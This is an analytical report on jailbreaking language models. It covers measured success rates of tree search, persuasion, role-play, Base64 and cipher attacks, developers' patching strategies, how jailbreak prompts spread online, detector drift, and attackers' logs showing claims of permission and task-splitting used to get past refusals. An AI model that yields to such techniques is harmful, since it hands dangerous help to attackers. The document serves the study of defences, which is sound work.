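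Fable 5 resisted tree search better than Opus 4.8 mostly because it returned more empty responses. Among attempts that got a non-empty response, tree search succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8, 9.7% against Fable 5 and 12.1% against Fable 5.1. Persuasion succeeded in 3.1%, 0.7% and 9.5% of such attempts, respectively, so the models' resistance to persuasion differed greatly even when they answered.

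The persuasion result is the most relevant to low-effort jailbreaks. Persuasion prompts count as static because they do not use the target's replies, although a model wrote a new one for each request. Fable 5 resisted them almost completely, but the newer Fable 5.1 did not. Franco used a newer attacker model against Fable 5.1, which may have exaggerated the difference, and is more certain of the direction of the change than of its size. A good result for one version of a model may not carry over to the next, and FAR.AI's July test did not include Fable 5.1.

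The absolute rates could be too low, because the judges reviewed only answers that an earlier automated check had flagged, and any successes it failed to flag were not counted. They could also be too high, since people have not audited a large sample of the answers that the judges confirmed. The ranking depends partly on how many judges had to agree. Fable 5 had the lowest rate at every threshold, but Opus 4.8 did slightly worse than Fable 5.1 when one or two votes were enough.

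The adaptive attacks usually succeeded within the first one or two rounds of rewriting, if at all. With the right software, running one therefore takes little personal effort, much like copying a static attack from a forum. But the attacker still has to find and set up the software, and a success yields one answer instead of a prompt that others can reuse.

In July 2026, a well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator said that he was withholding a method that worked on all models. Nobody else can check the claim while he keeps the method private. If it is true, it would not conflict with FAR.AI's results, which cover only combinations of 67 known techniques.

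Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had recently paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. In a passage quoted by Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, he says the classifiers did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one model while it strengthened monitoring. Missing the same share of attacks becomes more dangerous as models improve, because each answer that gets through can help an attacker more.

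## How patches change the mix of techniques

A developer who learns of a jailbreak can patch it by changing the model or its safeguards so that the jailbreak stops working. A patch can target the wording of one circulating prompt, a whole family of techniques, or the harmful answer however the user got it. Suppose someone got the secret bread recipe by making the cooking assistant play a retired baker. The bakery has these options:

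| What the bakery patches | What it blocks | What an attacker can still do | Honest users affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact prompt | copies of that prompt | reword it | almost none |
| Role-play in general | requests made through a character | encode the request, or claim to be the head baker | people who want a story or a character |
| The recipe itself | any readable answer that contains it | ask for it in code, or one step at a time | the real head baker, and anyone asking about similar bread |

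### Patching one prompt

Some developers do not block even the exact text of a famous prompt, as the public jailbreak that worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro shows.

In November 2023, OpenAI seems to have made a somewhat broader patch to GPT-3.5, then a model behind ChatGPT. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested three versions of the model from that year with 390 questions on subjects that OpenAI's usage policy restricted, asked both plainly and inside jailbreak prompts that people had shared online. The table shows how often the model answered.

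| Version | Plain questions | Widespread jailbreaks, average | Most effective widespread jailbreak | Less common jailbreaks, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% |
| June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% |
| November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% |

Plain questions often worked because some were about subjects the model usually discussed, such as legal advice and political lobbying. By November, a user was four times as likely to get an answer by asking plainly as by adding a widespread jailbreak. The new refusals must have depended largely on the text of the jailbreaks, since the questions had not changed. The model refused to calculate 1 + 1 when the question was placed inside one of these prompts. Shen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard. It probably did more than block a list of famous prompts, because less common ones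 also stopped working.

Rewording partly undid the patch. When Shen and colleagues put typing errors into 5% of the words, the success rate of the most effective prompt rose from 47.7% to 77.8%. It usually took fewer than ten rewrites to beat a prompt's original rate. But no method of rewording raised the average prompt's success rate above 38.8%, compared with 68.5% in March. The patch therefore still stopped many people who changed a few words.

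Few people put innocent questions inside copied jailbreaks, so a patch that makes the model refuse even 1 + 1 there does little harm. A broader patch would affect more people. Shen and colleagues found that most of the jailbreak prompts were close in meaning to ordinary prompts for games and stories, which also ask the model to play a character.

### Patching a family of techniques

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) calculates what a developer gains by repairing a weakness that many attacks share. (In a Stackelberg model, one side moves first and the other responds.) Suppose there are N possible attacks, and in each round of testing the developer comes across one at random and repairs it. When k attacks remain unrepaired, the developer waits N/k rounds on average to find one of them. Adding up these waits gives the expected time to repair everything:

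N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N).

For 1,000 attacks, that is about 7,485 rounds. If the attacks fall into ten families of 100 and each repair fixes a whole family, the same formula with N = 10 gives about 29 rounds. Repairing the more than 100 million possible combinations of known techniques one at a time would take about 1.9 billion rounds.

This calculation assumes that each repair covers its whole family and that nobody invents new attacks. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much of a family a developer can block after seeing one example. They used six attack strategies, including ciphers and gradual escalation. For each one, a language model wrote 1,000 variations on the observed example, aimed at different harmful requests. The researchers then used these variations to improve a filter that screened prompts for GPT-4o and two small open-weight models.

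The best method, which retrained the filter, cut the success rate of new attacks using the same strategies by 99.6% on average, and that of altered versions by 93.6%. In one altered version, the filter was tested on requests in Morse code after being trained on requests in two other codes. Another method, which had a language model write patterns that matched the text of the attacks, was also very effective against the original strategies but lost much more of its effect on the altered versions. A developer who intends to patch a family of attacks can therefore end up patching mostly its wording.

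All the methods increased refusals of ordinary messages to ChatGPT, by a margin that Peng and colleagues considered acceptable. The retrained filter caused the smallest increase. But the messages came from a collection that its makers had already screened for inappropriate content, and the filter had trained on other messages from the same collection. The test may therefore understate how often novelists, programmers and others would have honest requests refused because they look like attacks. Peng and colleagues also tested only variations on attack strategies the developer had seen, not a switch to a different family of strategies.

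Researchers have also begun to measure the side effects of patches that edit a model's internal activity. *PatchBench* (2026) collects prompts that drew a clearly harmful and usable answer from a particular model. A researcher can patch one of these failures and check whether the patch also worsens the model's responses to similar prompts.

### Patching the harmful answer

A filter that checks answers does not have to recognise the jailbreak technique, and on average it can inconvenience honest users very little. Cunningham and colleagues reported that Anthropic's newer classifiers had a refusal rate of 0.05% over a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and added about 3.5% to the compute required.

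An average refusal rate this low can still mean frequent refusals for a small group. Suppose that one request in 1,000 comes from a specialist whose legitimate work resembles what the filter is meant to block. If every refused request came from these specialists, the filter would be blocking half of their requests. Cunningham and colleagues' figure does not show how the refusals were distributed among users.

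An attacker can try to hide the harmful content from the filter by asking for an encoded answer or by spreading it over several sessions. One session with the cooking assistant might cover the flour and another the rising time, so that neither contains enough of the recipe to trigger the filter. This kind of filter also works less well in computer security, where the same program can test its owner's network or attack someone else's.

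### Claude v1.3 and Grok 4.5

Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 against harmful role-play, so its results show what can happen when a developer concentrates on one family of techniques. The table compares them with GPT-4's on the 32 requests that Wei and colleagues used.

| Technique | GPT-4 complied | Claude v1.3 complied |
|---|---|---|
| Popular role-play prompt | 75% | 0% |
| "Developer mode" persona | 53% | 0% |
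| Request for an encyclopedia article | 38% | 0% |
| Sensitive phrases split into pieces | 34% | 59% |
| Request placed among unrelated instructions | 44% | 47% |
| Request and answer in Base64 | 34% | 38% |

Only one role-play attack on Claude had any success in Wei and colleagues' results, although they say that all of them failed. It was a developer-mode prompt that also scripted a mock refusal followed by a change of mind, and it succeeded on three of the 32 requests (9%).

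Yet for every request, at least one of the 28 attacks worked on Claude. On the larger set of 317 requests, two combined attacks got answers to 99%. An attacker would have needed different techniques for Claude than for GPT-4, but could have gotten answers to nearly every request from either. The training also made Claude refuse a harmless control request when it came inside a role-play prompt.

Wei and colleagues did not test a version of Claude without the role-play training, and Claude and GPT-4 differed in many other ways, so the table cannot show that this training caused all of the difference on role-play. It does show that a model can strongly resist one family of techniques while only weakly resisting others.

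The patch in Grok 4.5 seems to target a subject, biology, rather than a technique. None of the ten universal biology jailbreaks that Timm and colleagues found in Grok 4.3 were still universal in Grok 4.5. But the newer model was no more resistant in the other four domains, and random search found more universal jailbreaks overall than it had in Grok 4.3.

For someone who wants dangerous biological information, a patch that blocks the subject is harder to get around than one that blocks a technique. Against Claude v1.3, an attacker could ask for the same thing using a different technique. Against Grok 4.5, the attacker would need an untested technique or another model. Timm and colleagues point out that terrorists blocked by one model can look for a weaker one.

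The zero for Grok 4.5 is less reassuring because the automated grader missed about a third of real successes in biology. If it missed that share for every attack, even a perfect jailbreak would score only about 66%, below the 75% needed to count as universal. Ten attacks did pass on Grok 4.3, so the grader must have missed more successes for some attacks than for others, but it may still have overlooked some universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5. However, the same grader judged both versions, so grading errors alone probably don't explain the fall from ten to none.

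Second, all the test requests were harmful, so the result doesn't show whether the model now refuses harmless requests more often. A model that refused every biology question, including a student's question about how vaccines work, would also have scored zero.

Weak points have also moved between versions of Claude. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), Franco found Opus 4.8 weakest on operational and technical requests and Fable 5 weakest on requests for information. Fable 5.1 was weakest on requests where persuasion helped. Testers would therefore need to check each kind of harm separately in a new version.

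### How public jailbreaks spread and age

Shen and colleagues also traced how jailbreaks circulate. They collected 1,405 prompts from December 2022 to December 2023, mostly from Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and sorted them into 131 groups by similarity of wording.

A group of jailbreak prompts usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached websites an average of 23 days later. Developers who watched the forums might have had about three weeks to patch a jailbreak before it reached a wider public. This advantage probably shrank after September 2023, when websites became the source of more than 75% of the jailbreak prompts. Some Discord users asked others not to repost their prompts, so that developers would not find them. One group of prompts took 109 days to spread from Discord to websites and 142 days to reach Reddit.

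About 91% of the groups contained fewer than nine prompts. These small groups stayed in circulation for 42 days on average, compared with 208 days for the 11 larger groups. The group around the original "Do Anything Now" prompt stopped spreading after October 2023, possibly because OpenAI kept patching it.

Of 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 shared only one, while 28 kept refining and sharing prompts for more than 100 days. A few persistent users can therefore supply new versions to many people who only copy them.

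Jailbreak prompts also grew longer, with peaks in June, September and November 2023, when OpenAI released updates with stronger security. Users may have responded to the patches by adding more techniques. But the correlation between prompt length and success was only 0.16, which was not statistically significant.

### How quickly a detector goes out of date

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, measured how such changes affect a filter. They collected about 3,900 jailbreak prompts and 19,650 harmless ones, dated from February to December 2023, and trained a small language model on the first month's prompts to tell the two apart. When the filter was set to wrongly flag 0.1% of harmless prompts, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

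The detector then classified each week's new prompts, and its next version learned from those labels as if they were correct. This kept the miss rate to 0.3% without further human labelling, which matched the result of having people label every prompt.

Training a detector on its own guesses could easily reinforce its mistakes, but it worked here because the jailbreaks changed slowly, so the old detector still classified most new ones correctly. It worked less well when people had labelled only the first week of data instead of the first month. The self-trained detector then missed 2.7% of jailbreaks, even at a setting that allowed three times as many false alarms.

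Part of the timeline is simulated, which may have made detection easier. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks are samples from 76 prompts on JailbreakChat, a website where users voted on which jailbreaks worked. For each day, Piet and colleagues drew ten prompts at random, favouring either those with the most votes or those gaining votes fastest, and paired each draw with a different harmful request. Each prompt therefore appears about 39 times on average, with only the request changed. Real users may reword their prompts, but a detector trained on last week's copies should easily recognise this week's.

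Most of the other jailbreaks come from Shen and colleagues' collection, so the two studies are not independent evidence about how jailbreaks change. Piet and colleagues relabelled the collection and removed many prompts that did not suit their purpose. They also assume that attackers do not know about the detector or try to get around it.

The self-trained detector did badly on two kinds of computer-generated jailbreak that were missing from its training data, catching 10% of the successful attacks of one kind and 14% of the other.

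A second system, active monitoring, was built for such cases and judges a prompt by its effect. When a prompt produces a harmful answer, the system replaces the harmful request with ten others in turn and counts how many kinds of harm the new answers contain. If there are at least five, the surrounding text probably works as a general jailbreak. Active monitoring caught 51% and 79% of the same successful attacks. It acts only after a harmful answer has appeared, so it cannot prevent the first success, but it can find examples for a developer to patch.

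### Newer data

Studies that follow jailbreaks over time still rely heavily on data from 2023. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (October 2026) cites Piet and colleagues as its evidence that detectors get worse. It proposes a monitor that tracks changes in the overall pattern of incoming attacks and signals when a provider should recalibrate its filters. The monitor does not determine whether a particular prompt is a successful jailbreak.

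In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) analysed about 104,000 conversations sampled from the more than two million they had collected. They compared jailbreak attempts with ordinary conversations on measures such as vocabulary, readability and how predictable the text was, and found that the two overlapped almost completely. In the data they could follow over time, attempts did not become more complex, while the models' answers became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way.

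These results suggest that most users do not respond to better defences with increasingly elaborate prompts. But Creo and colleagues identified jailbreak attempts by whether an automatic classifier rated the user's messages as toxic. A polite claim to be the head baker would count as ordinary conversation, and so would a harmful request in Base64 unless the classifier could decode it. An angry insult with no jailbreak would count as an attempt. The study therefore cannot show whether users moved from one technique to another.

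### What attackers typed

In August 2026, Cisco Talos found that attackers relied on plain claims of permission, without sophisticated encoding. It based this finding on prompt logs and other files that the attackers had left behind while using AI. Attackers often said that they owned the systems, or described the work as a security competition or bug bounty. Others split a project into tasks that each looked harmless, or described the tasks in neutral language.

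Models sometimes resisted. One objected to an attacker's project, but only after building the basic tools. Others asked for proof of permission or refused to run an exploit. One attacker gave up on a model that kept refusing and switched to an uncensored one, which did the work. Cisco Talos does not report how many requests succeeded or failed, so its cases show that simple claims can work but not how often.

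It was also hard to tell which people in the logs were attackers. Some may have been honest security testers, and at least one appeared to be a legitimate researcher with a written list of authorised targets.

These methods are hard to patch. Blocking one wording does little, because attackers can claim permission in many other ways. Refusing everyone who claims to be testing security would block honest testers. A filter on answers may miss the attack because the answer looks like ordinary code, especially if the attacker has split the task into parts.

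### Why the attackers did not use encoding

Defences may have pushed users away from encoding. Simple ciphers now rarely work on many models, and people may have stopped trying them after they failed or after hearing that they no longer worked. A model can resist a popular technique almost completely and still be vulnerable to others, as Claude v1.3 was.

If this had happened during the recorded sessions, the logs should contain failed attempts at encoding, followed by a switch to another technique. Cisco Talos describes refusals that led users to argue further or change models, but no failed attempts at encoding. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because users could have learned to avoid encoding earlier or from other people.

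The other explanation is that most attackers never needed encoding. Even in 2023, none of the 11 largest groups of jailbreak prompts that Shen and colleagues found was built around it. The prompts relied mainly on characters, fictional settings and orders to ignore the rules. This evidence is also incomplete, because people usually share a template to which each user adds a request, and some users may have encoded theirs.

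Encoding is also inconvenient for a long programming project, where the user and model exchange many messages and work on the same files. If a plain claim of permission is enough, a cipher adds work and may make the model less accurate.

Expert attacks on stronger defences look very different. Most of the jailbreaks that Zhu and colleagues tested were ciphers, which disguised both the request and the answer. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced testers trying to break safeguards in real use, including some at the UK and US government institutes for AI safety. The researchers chose the jailbreaks for variety, so the proportion does not show how common ciphers are, but it suggests that encoding is still useful against filters that read prompts and answers. A patch for harmful answers could therefore push determined attackers towards encoding, while people who face weaker defences keep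 using plain claims.

The second explanation seems more likely for the attackers in the Cisco Talos logs, but the logs are not enough to establish which explanation is right. Showing that defences changed people's behaviour would require comparable records from before and after a patch. Cisco Talos describes a set of cases but does not measure how often people used each technique over time.

The way the logs came to light also matters. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, attackers exposed them online by accident. People careful enough to disguise their requests may also be careful enough to protect their files. Suppose that 20% of attackers use encoding and 1% of these expose their logs, compared with 10% of the other attackers. The share of exposed logs that contain encoding would then be

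(0.20 × 0.01) / (0.20 × 0.01 + 0.80 × 0.10) ≈ 2.4%.

With these invented numbers, a researcher who found 50 exposed logs would have about a 29% chance of seeing no encoding, even though one attacker in five used it.

The logs also came mainly from machines running coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor. Axios reports that the attackers mostly used closed models. In programming, a user can often plausibly claim to own a system or to be testing it, and can easily divide a project into ordinary tasks. People asking about biological weapons would have fewer believable reasons to give and might choose other techniques. The logs contain little information about people who gave up after a refusal, or who used an uncensored model on their own computer from the start.

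A provider's records would be better evidence because they could show how often the same users tried each technique before and after a patch, including failed attempts. They would still miss anyone who had moved to another provider.
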